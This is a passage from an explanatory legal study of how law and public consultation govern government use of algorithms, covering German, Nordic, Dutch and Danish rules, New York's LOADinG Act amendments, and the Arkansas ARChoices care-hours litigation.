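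Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects to how legislators rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice or override good advice in biased ways. Requiring review can then make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed system and present the reviewer as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame instead of whoever chose the system. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

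The two randomised trials are some evidence against Green's pessimism, since officials in both seem to have made good use of a score. But both trials compared officials who had a score with officials who did not, so neither tested whether a reviewer makes a bad system safe, which is the assumption behind the policies he criticises. Allegheny's faulty scores come closer to testing this. Screeners there corrected many mistakes but missed others. If the county had kept the tool and abolished their review, every faulty score would have gone uncorrected.

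Green's proposal holds even if human reviewers are of some use. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require the agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. A trial like the one in Colorado could supply some of that evidence. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before the system went into use, a step that neither Article 14 nor the Colorado act requires.

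## When a statute must come first

Some countries already require approval before an agency automates a decision, although their laws demand less evidence than Green would. In the strongest form of democratic approval, an agency may not automate a decision until a law permits it. An automated decision made without such a law is unlawful, even if the software is accurate and an official would have reached the same result.

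How much this protects families depends on what counts as permission. Maya's county might cite any of the following laws, whose wording is invented.

| Kind of law | Wording | What the legislators have considered |
|---|---|---|
| A general power to run a service | "The agency shall receive and assess reports of neglect." | Whether the service should exist |
| Permission to automate as such | "An agency may take decisions by automated means." | Whether a computer may decide, but not which program or with whose records |
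| Approval of one named system | "The agency may use the Family Risk Model to score reports, drawing on the records listed below." | That system, as it was on the day of the vote |

Every agency has a general power, so requiring a statute would change nothing if that power counted as permission. Approving a named system lets legislators examine the most detail, but the approval can go out of date. For example, Allegheny County's first tool predicted two outcomes, and the county later dropped one of them. If Pennsylvania's legislature had approved that tool by name, someone would have had to decide whether the new version needed another vote.

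### Germany's one-sentence rule

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, added as part of a reform of tax assessment, took effect in 2017. Authorities may use automatic equipment to issue an administrative act without human help if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) translate *Beurteilungsspielraum* as "margin of appreciation" in *Germany*, a chapter on automated administration.

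Suppose a town wants software to decide who gets a free school bus pass, with no official involved. Its lawyer would check four things:

1. The result must be an administrative act, meaning a measure that settles an individual case and has direct legal effect outside the authority. The refusal of a pass is one. A risk score that stays in the office is not, so section 35a does not apply to it.
2. Software must do the whole job. If an official takes one of the steps, the procedure is only partly automated and does not need this permission.
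3. Another provision must permit automation for this kind of decision, because section 35a does not do so itself. German lawyers generally accept a regulation made under a statute as well as a statute, but the town's internal instructions are not enough.
4. The law must leave the authority no choice. The town has discretion if it *may* give passes to children who live nearby. It has a margin of appreciation if the law gives it room to judge whether a condition is met, and courts check that judgment only in part.

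Exam marking is a standard German example of a margin of appreciation. A program that marks essays therefore could not decide alone whether a pupil passes the year, unless a more specific law made an exception.

The fourth condition leaves a gap for terms such as "particular hardship". If the town *must* give a pass in such cases, a court can fully review whether hardship exists, so the town has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Read literally, section 35a would let a program decide who is suffering hardship if a legal provision allowed it. For this reason, some scholars would limit the section to simple decisions, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for that reading in its legislative history.

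Fully automated decisions are rare in Germany. One of the few examples is the notice charging people the fee that pays for public broadcasting. A provision permitting such decisions need not contain much. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to issue fee notices automatically if there is no discretion or margin of appreciation. The provision approves a type of decision, so the broadcaster could replace its software without another vote.

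A family that shows the town broke section 35a may gain little. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that scholars tend to treat a missing permission as a procedural error, which makes the decision unlawful but not automatically void. Under section 46 of the act, a court need not set a decision aside if the error obviously made no difference to the result, so a child who lives too near the school would probably still have no pass. The family's position is stronger if the software decided something that called for discretion, because the decision is then also flawed in substance and may be void.

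### The looser rule for benefits and child welfare

Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits because the finance and social affairs ministries insisted on keeping their own. Section 31a of Social Code Book X, reproduced in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X*, lets an authority fully automate a decision if there is "no reason" for an official to handle the individual case. The authority needs no other law to permit this, and the section does not ban automating discretionary decisions.

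It does add one safeguard by requiring the authority to consider facts that a person supplies and that the automated process would miss. If a mother types into a comment box that she lost her job last week, and the program can't read the comment, the authority still has to consider it, which in practice means passing the case to an official.

Book X covers both the supplement that Germany pays to low-earning parents and the youth offices that protect children, so the families who depend most on the state have the weaker rule. A youth office still could not leave the assessment of a report like the one about Maya to a program, because Book VIII of the same code requires several professionals to assess the danger together. But they may look at a score while they do so. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find that German law does not strongly restrict software that only assists officials, although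 they warn that officials may come to accept its recommendations uncritically.

Most German states that have legislated on the question copied section 35a, but Bavaria's 2022 digital act drops both the requirement for separate permission and the ban on discretion. Instead, it requires authorities to check regularly that their algorithms are appropriate and objective, and to offer people advice and a hearing without a computer.

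### What parliament must decide itself

A score that only advises officials may still need a statute for another reason. Under the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*) of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, parliament must itself settle the questions that matter most for people's basic rights, rather than leave them to the administration. The doctrine rests partly on an idea of democracy in which an unbroken chain of legitimacy runs from the voters to every exercise of state power. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also apply this idea to automated decisions.

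The court developed the doctrine partly in disputes about schools. German lawyers had long considered pupils, like prisoners and soldiers, to be inside the state, so a ministry could govern them by internal instructions. The court abandoned that view in a 1972 case about a prisoner's letters, and parents could then challenge school rules that no parliament had approved.

Sex education was one such subject. The education ministers of the German states had agreed in 1968 to introduce it, and some parents objected. In December 1977 the court held that schools could teach it without parents' consent, as long as they told parents about the content and methods in good time and respected different convictions. But it also held that a parliament had to decide by statute whether to introduce the subject, because the decision affected parents' right to bring up their children and the child's right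 to develop freely. Schools could teach the biological facts without a statute, and parliament could leave the details of lessons to the education authorities.

In 1981, the court ruled that a statute had to specify when a school could dismiss a pupil who kept failing, but that a ministry could regulate the less serious matter of who repeats a year.

By that standard, a program that allocates bus passes by distance would hardly be essential. A model that used health and police records to score every family reported to a youth office probably would be, because it would intrude on the privacy and family life of many people who have done nothing wrong. This is an inference from the school cases, and a court might treat the score as a minor aid to professionals who make the decisions.

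The closest ruling about software concerns the police. Hesse had passed a law that allowed its police to mine data with software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had followed with a similar law. In February 2023 the Constitutional Court found both laws unconstitutional because they permitted very broad analysis of people's data without strong enough grounds. The court held that the legislature must itself set the main limits on the data and methods, but may leave details to published administrative rules. A German parliament therefore could not satisfy the doctrine by passing a single sentence that permits an intrusive system.

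### Finland, Sweden and the GDPR

Finland's constitution requires any use of public power to be based on an act of parliament, and it holds officials responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. Automated decisions were hard to reconcile with these requirements because no official had made them. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman concluded that the tax administration's automated decisions had no adequate basis in law. Parliament responded with general legislation, which took effect on 1 May 2023.

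A Finnish authority may now decide a case automatically if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. The program must follow rules that people have written in advance from the applicable law, so a model that has learned its own rules from past cases cannot be used to decide. Anyone who receives an automated refusal must be able to ask the authority for a free review by a person. The authority must also document its rules and take a formal decision before it uses the process.

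Sweden's permission is much shorter. Under the Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in July 2018, one official, several officials together or an automated process can make a decision. The act has no separate condition about discretion. Parliament extended the permission to municipalities in July 2022. If Gothenburg had allocated its school places after that date, Charlotta Kronblad would have lost her argument that the city had no power to automate the decisions. She could still have argued that the software measured the wrong distance.

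Both countries must also comply with the GDPR. A public body that makes a solely automated decision will usually need the exception in Article 22(2)(b), which covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, because people are rarely free to refuse consent when the state asks for it. The exception applies only if the same law lays down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

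Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR does not necessarily require a parliamentary vote, because Recital 41 leaves each country's constitution to determine whether a legal basis must be an act of parliament. Sweden has a harder time than Finland meeting the article's condition about safeguards. Finland put the review and other protections next to the provision permitting automated decisions, whereas the Swedish sentence permitting them relies on duties elsewhere in administrative law, such as the duty to give reasons.

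### A Danish municipality that needed an exemption

Gladsaxe, a municipality on the edge of Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children before anyone reported them. Its planned model would have given families points for circumstances that appeared in public records. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dentist's appointment for 300. An unemployed mother with depression whose son had missed a dentist's appointment would have scored 3,800.

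Danish law did not allow the municipality to combine such records about families that nobody was worried about, so it sought an exemption under a scheme for local experiments. In 2018 the national government proposed similar tools for the whole country as part of its plan against what it called parallel societies. Critics attacked the proposal as mass surveillance of families. That December, a thief took a Gladsaxe computer that held personal data on about 20,000 residents, which probably weakened support for the proposal. The government shelved it, and Gladsaxe never obtained the permission it needed to run the model.

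Because Gladsaxe needed a legal exemption to use its model, Danes could debate its points system before any family was scored. In New York City, the child welfare agency ACS had used its severe-harm model for about seven years before The Markup described its variables. The Danish requirement may also have had a drawback. When an agency needs permission, delay alone can stop a project, and nobody found out whether the Gladsaxe model would have led social workers to children in danger.

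### SyRI: a statute that did not survive

The Dutch system SyRI ("system risk indication") had the parliamentary approval that Gladsaxe lacked. An act in force from 2014 named the system and gave its purpose as finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. A government decree under the act let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing, benefits and education. The government went ahead despite criticism from the Council of State and the data protection authority.

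In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Dutch judges cannot strike down an act on constitutional grounds, as parents in the childcare benefits affair found, but they can refuse to apply one that conflicts with a treaty.

The court accepted that the state had a legitimate reason to fight fraud, but found too few safeguards for so serious an intrusion. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the judges nor the people flagged could check how the system worked. People also did not automatically learn that the system had flagged them. The court saw a danger of discrimination as well, because authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system.

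The act had left the list of data categories to the decree, and neither text set out the indicators or how the model weighed them. Members of parliament had therefore approved SyRI by name without seeing the part that later troubled the judges. A more detailed act might have survived, but it would have had to disclose more than the government was willing to in court.

### General child welfare statutes in the United States

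American child welfare agencies usually rely on the general laws that give them the job of screening reports for authority to use predictive models. The federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act supports this, because it requires states that want its grants to have procedures for screening reports and assessing risk and safety. A county's lawyer would argue that a predictive model is one way to assess risk, as the paper questionnaires were before it. Legislatures don't want to vote on every administrative tool, and courts generally read a power to do a job as including the ordinary means of doing it.

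The county's position is weaker on data, because a power to assess reports does not override the laws that protect particular records. With few exceptions, federal law lets a state use Medicaid patients' information only for purposes connected with running Medicaid. It also has separate, strict rules on records of drug and alcohol treatment. If Maya's mother found that her treatment records had been used without permission to produce the 9, she would have a better argument than if she objected only that no statute mentions software.

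Several doctrines limit how much power a legislature may hand over, but the federal nondelegation doctrine does not require very specific permission. Congress need only give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied this test again in 2025, when it upheld the charges that fund internet access for schools, libraries and others. State courts apply their own versions to state legislatures, and some are stricter.

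A nondelegation claim is poorly suited to a complaint about software. It challenges the legislature's grant of power, and the power to screen reports is the same whether a worker uses a model, a questionnaire or neither. A court that accepted the claim would have to stop the hotline from screening reports at all.

The major questions doctrine fits better, because it concerns whether an old statute covers a new use. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. But the doctrine restrains federal agencies, and a court would struggle to find that one county's hotline has such significance. The doctrine would more plausibly apply to a federal order requiring every state to use a predictive model.

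*Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017) may matter more to counties that buy their models. Pennsylvania law had required doctors to measure injured workers' disabilities by the latest edition of a guide from the American Medical Association. The state's Supreme Court struck down that requirement because the legislature had let a private body change the formula whenever it liked. A statute that bound counties to whatever score a vendor's latest software produced would be open to the same objection. Allegheny County chose its own tool and lets supervisors overrule it, so *Protz* is of little help to a family there.

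None of these doctrines is likely to force a county to wait for a statute first. A state could impose that requirement by law, and New York's legislature considered doing so.

### New York's LOADinG Act

An early draft of the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, prohibited state agencies from using automated systems in delivering public assistance, including help with child care and education, unless the use was "specifically authorized in law". The same rule applied to any function with a material impact on a person's rights, safety or welfare.

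The draft's definition included software that only supports a human decision, so an agency could not have avoided the requirement by calling a score advice. A general power to screen reports would hardly have been specific enough. The draft left open whether a law permitting automation in general would be enough. It also applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered ACS, a city agency, unless a court treated the city as acting on the state's behalf.

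The draft required a law specifically authorising these uses, but that requirement was dropped before the vote. The New York State Senate's final text instead let an agency use a system for the same purposes if the system was subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review". The reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use and have authority to change the result. An agency could therefore meet the new condition with its own staff.

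Agencies also had to test each system for accuracy and bias, and to stop using it if the assessment found discriminatory results. They had to send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses at least 30 days before they started using the system, but the legislature would have had no vote.

The final amendment came on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill, according to Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. It also barred agencies from using automation to dismiss state employees, cut their hours or take over their duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 21, 2024, and the rules on human review and impact assessments were due to take effect a year later.

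New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A00433* (2025), the companion text to the bill amending the LOADinG Act, removes both the human review requirement and the impact assessments. The sponsor's memorandum, as the Manhattan Institute summarises it, described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome. Open States' *S 822* (2025) records that Governor Hochul signed the amending bill on February 14, 2025. New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing privately with legislative leaders on changes, which the legislature then passes as a second bill. By the Manhattan Institute's count, Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

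In their place, the February law created a public inventory of state agencies' AI systems. It also kept the main job protections. Even supporters had trouble following the changes. In June 2025 the teachers' union New York State United Teachers (2025) wrote that the February law required continued human review, but the law had removed that requirement.

The union was supporting another bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 7599-C* (2025), which Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). It covered counties, cities and school districts, so it would have applied to ACS and to a school that used dropout warnings. It restored the impact assessments but only part of the rule on human review. The 2024 act had prohibited unreviewed systems outright for the listed purposes, while the new act mentioned human review only in describing which agencies had to carry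 out an assessment. An agency whose software ran without any review might have argued that the assessment requirement didn't apply to it.

These provisions would have taken effect on December 19, 2026, but New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed them. Hochul signed it on February 13, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). For the second time, New York had enacted rules on impact assessment and human review and repealed them before they bound any agency. The same law extended the job protections, which expire in July 2028, to employees of counties, cities and towns.

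The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, strongly criticises the job protections. It argues that an accountability law has become a law for public employees, and that agencies cannot give routine tasks to software even if nobody loses any pay. In its view, public services will become slower and more expensive. The bill texts support its chronology, but the legislature began losing control earlier than its account suggests, when the authorisation clause was removed in June 2024.

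Sponsors and unions described their aims for the bill differently. In New York State Assembly's *Assembly Passes First in the Nation Legislation to Provide Oversight and Assessment*, Assemblyman Steve Otis called automated systems "great tools for improving services" that needed safeguards to keep them under human control. Mario Cilento, president of the state's AFL-CIO union federation, wanted AI to make government more efficient without replacing "jobs or human decision-making". In a statement on the signed act (PEF (2024)), the Public Employees Federation hoped the act would bring transparency and praised its approach to managing the workforce.

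The two aims overlap, because if an agency cannot hand a caseworker's duties to a program, the caseworker is still there to question the program's output. But the protection belongs to the employee, and a mother whose benefits stop has no obvious way to invoke it. It also covers only duties that employees already perform. If an agency starts to score every family in its files, a task nobody did by hand, it can argue that it has transferred no one's work.

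New Yorkers still have the inventory. Its definition of AI systems expressly includes those that influence decisions about child welfare, education and eligibility for benefits. It excludes programs that only apply fixed rules, so a system like the one that dropped DiJuana Davis's children from Medicaid in Tennessee might not appear. The inventory also omits the models that ACS uses, because they belong to the city and it lists only state agencies' systems.

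## Rulemaking and public consultation before a system is used

An agency that can adopt a model without a new statute may still have to tell the public first and listen to objections. American law generally requires a hearing for decisions about individuals and leaves general policies to the political process, a distinction that comes from two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver. Software has features of both, since an agency adopts it as a general policy and then uses it in decisions about individuals.

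### A paving bill and a general tax increase

In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court voided charges that Denver had imposed on landowners for paving the street along their land. The owners had 30 days to object in writing, and they sent the city council a long list of complaints, including that some plots had gained less from the paving than the city was charging for them. The council confirmed the charges in a special session without telling the owners it was meeting. The Court held that the council could decide to pave the street without hearing the owners, but had to hear them about the charges. A chance to write to the council was not enough, because the owners had a right to support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal".

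A few years later, Colorado's tax authorities raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A landowner complained that nobody had heard its objections. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the landowner. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote that a government could not give everyone a direct voice in a rule that applies to more than a few people. He wrote that their protection is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". He distinguished the paving case because it involved a few owners, each affected on individual grounds.

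A risk model resembles both cases. A family's score is f(x), where x is the family's records and f is the formula that turns any family's records into a number. A false entry in x is like the paving bill because it concerns one family, who may be able to correct it. The choice of f affects everyone the county might score, so it is like the 40 percent increase. Maya's score of 9 comes mostly from two old reports about her mother's former partner. The mistake is in x if those reports were false, and in f if they were true but a partner who moved out years ago should not count. Her mother would need to see both x and f to tell which.

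Denver's landowners had no right to a hearing about the 40 percent increase, but they knew about it and could vote against the politicians responsible. Voters can't do that if an analyst at a software company sets the weights and the county never publishes them. A family reported to a hotline usually gets no hearing about x either, because an investigation alone takes away nothing that due process protects.

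### When a formula counts as a rule

Rulemaking statutes give people some say that the Constitution does not. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains its final version. The act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. States have similar acts.

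The exemptions from public consultation matter more than the definition of a rule. Federal agencies do not have to take public comments on guidance (which includes interpretations of existing law and general statements of policy) or on rules about their own organisation and procedure. Many states also exempt internal management, and a legislature can exempt particular subjects. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites a 2001 state case about a prison department's policy on the cost of confinement. The court agreed that the policy was "clearly a rule" because it applied to every inmate, but the legislature had exempted rules of that kind from the usual procedure.

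Judges look at what a policy does as well as what the agency calls it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a guidance document is binding in practice if officials in the field treat it as controlling. In *EPIC v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), the same court reviewed the government's decision to screen airline passengers with body scanners instead of metal detectors. The government called this a change of procedure, since passengers went through a checkpoint either way. The court found the scanners so much more intrusive that the public should have had a chance to comment. It still let the government keep using them while it consulted the public, and the final rule was not issued until 2016.

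The same reasoning gives different answers for three systems that an agency might use for children.

| System | Can staff depart from the result? | Agency's best argument for an exemption | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula sets a disabled child's weekly hours of home help | No | The formula only carries out an existing rule | A rule, unless existing law already settles every step |
| A hotline must investigate every report that scores 8 or more | No | The instruction only organises the agency's work | Probably a rule, though a court could disagree |
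| A screener sees a score and then decides | Yes | The score is guidance | Exempt, unless staff treat it as binding |

The mandatory threshold is the hardest to classify. In *American Hospital Association v. Bowen* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the government tell its contractors which hospital cases to review without first taking public comments, because this directed only the contractors' attention and did not change what hospitals had to do. A child welfare agency could make the same argument about its threshold, which determines whom caseworkers visit but does not change the legal definition of neglect. But a family loses much more privacy when a caseworker searches its home than a hospital does when its files are reviewed. In the invented county with 10,000 reports, moving from the strict threshold to the original one flagged 1,240 more children. A change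 with that effect seems closer to the introduction of body scanners than to a routine office procedure.

Whether an advisory score counts as a rule or as guidance depends on how staff use it. If screeners often disregard it, the agency has a good case for calling it guidance. If they investigate nearly every family above a certain score, a parent could argue that the score has become a rule, but would need the agency's records to prove it. Allegheny's tool falls in between, because the software defaults to an investigation at the highest scores but a supervisor can override it.

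Many child welfare agencies are run by counties or cities, and state rulemaking acts often cover only state agencies. Pennsylvania's act does not cover counties, so Allegheny County could introduce its tool without formal rulemaking even if the tool otherwise counted as a rule. New York City has its own rulemaking law, which exempts internal management that doesn't materially affect the public's rights. The city's child welfare agency, ACS, would presumably rely on that exemption for its severe-harm model.

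### Arkansas: care hours set by a formula

The most detailed American dispute over whether an agency had to consult the public about an algorithm concerned elderly and disabled adults in Arkansas, not children. Medicaid pays aides to help these adults with dressing, washing and eating at home.

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. On January 1, 2016, the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) merged two programmes into one called ARChoices and replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm. The algorithm sorted people into "resource utilization groups" by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Most could now get fewer than 40 hours a week, whereas some could previously get up to 56. By May 2016, 47 percent of the people assessed had lost hours, 43 percent had gained some and 10 percent had no change, according to the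 Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018).

Those percentages make the change look almost neutral, but they do not show how many hours people gained or lost. DHS had published no data on that, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs. Most of the roughly 100 people who had come to Legal Aid for help in the previous year had been receiving 40 hours or more and had lost 20 to 60 percent of those hours. People who seek a lawyer are not typical, so these figures do not show the average loss.

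Legal Aid brought two kinds of claim, roughly matching the two Denver cases. In federal court, it argued that individuals had received inadequate notice. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and had advanced dementia, had lost 11 of her 46 weekly hours. A judge ruled for the plaintiffs in 2016, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Better letters would have helped people like Jacobs contest their own assessments, but the state could still have kept the formula.

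In January 2017, Legal Aid challenged the formula itself in state court for seven people who had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours. The case is named after one of them, Bradley Ledgerwood. Arkansas law required DHS to give at least 30 days' public notice of a new rule and to take comments. DHS's published notice of the ARChoices rules did not mention the new way of allocating hours (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*). A letter told participants that they would go on receiving "the same services", so even someone who read both documents carefully would have had no reason to object.

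Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred DHS from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in 2017. The court agreed that the plaintiffs would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and held that they did not have to go through the agency's own appeals before suing, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

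On May 14, 2018, Griffen permanently barred DHS from using the method for anyone "unless or until" it had properly adopted a rule. He found that the move away from nurses' assessments had "both general applicability and future effect", which is close to the usual legal definition of a rule.

DHS circumvented the judge's ruling within three days by adopting an emergency rule that contained the same algorithm. Arkansas law lets an agency adopt such a rule without public notice if it finds "imminent peril to the public health, safety or welfare", or if it must comply with federal law. The rule needs legislators' approval and lasts no more than 120 days. Officials told a legislative subcommittee that they were processing about 1,300 applications a month and that the normal procedure would take 90 to 100 days. The subcommittee approved the rule. Tom Masseau, then director of Disability Rights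 Arkansas, said this took about ten minutes and that the people affected had no chance to speak. He also said DHS could have started the normal procedure when the plaintiffs sued, 16 months earlier.

At a hearing on May 23, the official who had signed the justification for the emergency rule testified that she knew of no facts establishing an imminent peril. DHS had said that federal rules prevented it from returning to the nurses, but another official did not know of anyone who had asked the federal government whether DHS could use a different method. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured", suspended the rule and held DHS in contempt of court.

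DHS then took public comments and held five hearings around the state in July. The House and Senate public health committees recommended against approval. One legislator, Miller, who had himself lost care hours because of the algorithm, said he didn't want to delay other people's services but didn't want DHS to use the method either, "because it sucks", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. But by the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting without any care hours, and another 2,411 people were overdue for reassessment. In September a different legislative panel let the rule through, with no objections from its members. Its chairman, Kim Hammer, told the disabled people who had testified that this was "not the system we want", according to the newspaper. Griffen lifted his ban on October 8.

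In April 2019, the state's highest court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), Justice Shawn Womack reasoned that Griffen had required only that DHS adopt the rule properly, and that the statute allowed it to use the emergency procedure. DHS had given written reasons, and legislators had accepted them. Chief Justice John Dan Kemp, dissenting, thought the court should have asked whether DHS was justified in declaring an emergency. The majority did not decide whether the emergency was real, because a permanent rule had by then replaced the emergency one.

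In December 2018 legislators approved replacing the algorithm with a method that adds up the minutes of help a person needs with each task, and DHS began using the new method in January. The hearings may not have caused the change, because DHS had said in May that it was already planning a new assessment. Disputes continued after the replacement. Within months, about 30 people had told Legal Aid that DHS had removed them from the programme under the new method, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports that the state agreed in 2023 to pay that amount to settle another lawsuit over cuts in ARChoices.

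*Ledgerwood* binds only Arkansas courts, but it would apply almost directly if a state agency used a formula to set a disabled child's hours of home help. It would also help families challenge a mandatory hotline threshold, because the threshold would replace screeners' judgment as the algorithm replaced the nurses'. A notice of "modernised intake technology" that did not mention that scores would trigger investigations would have much the same defect as the Arkansas notice. The case offers less help against an advisory score, because screeners keep their discretion.

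A child welfare agency would have a harder time than DHS claiming an emergency. DHS argued that without the algorithm it could not assess anyone, and thousands of people were waiting. If a court ordered an agency to stop using a hotline model, screeners could go back to reading reports without a score the same day. But an agency could easily write a statement about children in imminent peril, and the 2019 majority was willing to accept a written explanation that had satisfied legislators.

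### Policy made in code and contracts

According to Legal Aid's fact sheet, the director of the DHS division responsible for ARChoices and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm. If so, they could not have discussed it in much depth at a public hearing with the people whose hours they had cut.

The law professor Danielle Citron had described this problem a decade earlier in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Rulemaking settles general questions in public, so that a hearing can concentrate on one person's facts. Software combines rulemaking with individual decisions and can escape the safeguards of both. A programmer who translates a policy into code has to resolve ambiguities, and may change the policy without realising it. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules by 2007. The public could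 comment on the official rules, but the state used the code to determine who received benefits.

Citron also argued that the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* handles faults of this kind badly. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the code, and one family stands to lose $2,000 a year. A court that considers only this family will think the examination far too expensive. But if the same fault affects 700 families, together they lose $1.4 million a year, far more than the examination would cost.

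Her remedies included audit trails, public source code and opportunities for the public to help design and test systems. She also argued that agencies should not automate guidance that has never gone through rulemaking. Guidance is exempt from public comment partly because officials can depart from it, but they may no longer be able to do so once a programmer has turned it into code.

Citron's account applies best to software that is supposed to follow a written rule. With a predictive model, choosing which outcome to predict and what threshold to use is itself making policy.

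*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) focuses on who makes the policy choices built into these systems. Agencies usually buy machine learning systems under government contracting rules, which mainly concern price and competition between suppliers. One of the paper's examples is a tool that Wisconsin courts used to assess offenders' risk. The tool treated men and women differently, but it was not clear that the state had ever deliberated about this. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the evidence suggested that the vendor had made the decision.

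Mulligan and Bamberger argue that such a purchase can violate the ordinary requirement that agencies give reasons for their policies, since an agency can't explain a choice it didn't know it made. They want public deliberation only about software contracts in which the design settles a question of policy. They also recommend "contestable design", in which a system shows officials the assumptions and settings that involve a value judgment and lets them change these over time. For example, a hotline system could show how many more families it would flag at each lower threshold.

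Procurement reform would not cover every AI system. Some AI acquisitions may bypass the usual bidding process, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government*. A company that already supplies a county's case management software could add a risk score in a routine update, without the county needing to sign a new contract.

Ben Green's doubts about human review led him to favour public approval. He would extend notice and comment to state and federal agencies' use of algorithms. For cities, he suggests in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* a procedure modelled on local surveillance ordinances, which typically require a department to get the council's permission before it acquires surveillance technology. This procedure would cover the county and city agencies that state rulemaking acts leave out.

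Consultation causes delay. Idaho's budget tool needed recalibrating every year, and a state that had to consult for 90 to 100 days before each adjustment might stop adjusting its tool. A state could avoid most of the delay by consulting on the outcome, the sources of data and the threshold, and letting staff update the weights within published limits. It would need to consult again if it began to use hospital records, but not if another year of data slightly changed the weight of a missed appointment.

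### Consultation without a binding procedure

Agencies can also consult when no law requires it, and Allegheny County did more than most. It invited proposals in 2014, held public meetings before it began using the tool in 2016, and commissioned an ethics review from two outside academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill. They found the tool ethically acceptable, subject to safeguards, and the county published their report with its response.

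People in Pittsburgh could therefore argue about the tool before it scored anyone, but the county chose the reviewers, decided what to do with their advice, and could have introduced the tool even if everyone at the public meetings had opposed it. Dare had also reviewed an earlier model in New Zealand that Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the Allegheny tool's developers, had helped to build. This made him unusually well informed, though a sceptical parent might have preferred a reviewer who had not already assessed her work.

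In 2015, officials at the Ministry of Social Development proposed to use the New Zealand model to score about 60,000 newborn babies and wait two years to see which of them came to harm, without acting on the scores. The minister, Anne Tolley, had the power to stop the plan and did so. She wrote "not on my watch" on the proposal, and added that "these are children, not lab rats".

Tolley was an elected politician, so her veto was a form of democratic control, but it depended on the paper reaching her desk. The veto also stopped a useful test of the model. The study would not have taken services away from any child, and a trial in which nobody acts on the scores is one of the clearest ways to find out whether a model works, because intervening can prevent the harm the model predicted. She objected that officials would have had a list of babies they believed to be in danger and would have done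 nothing to protect them. A public consultation might have produced a better design, such as having an independent team hold the scores and disclose them only in extreme cases.

In Boston, the public stopped a system after seeing what it produced. The school district had asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an algorithm that would set school start times and bus routes together. In December 2017 the school committee voted for the general aim of later starts for teenagers. The district then published a timetable that changed the hours of about 85 percent of schools, with some elementary schools starting at 7:15 a.m. Parents protested, and the district withdrew the timetable within weeks. Defenders of the plan replied that the old hours had favoured better-off families.

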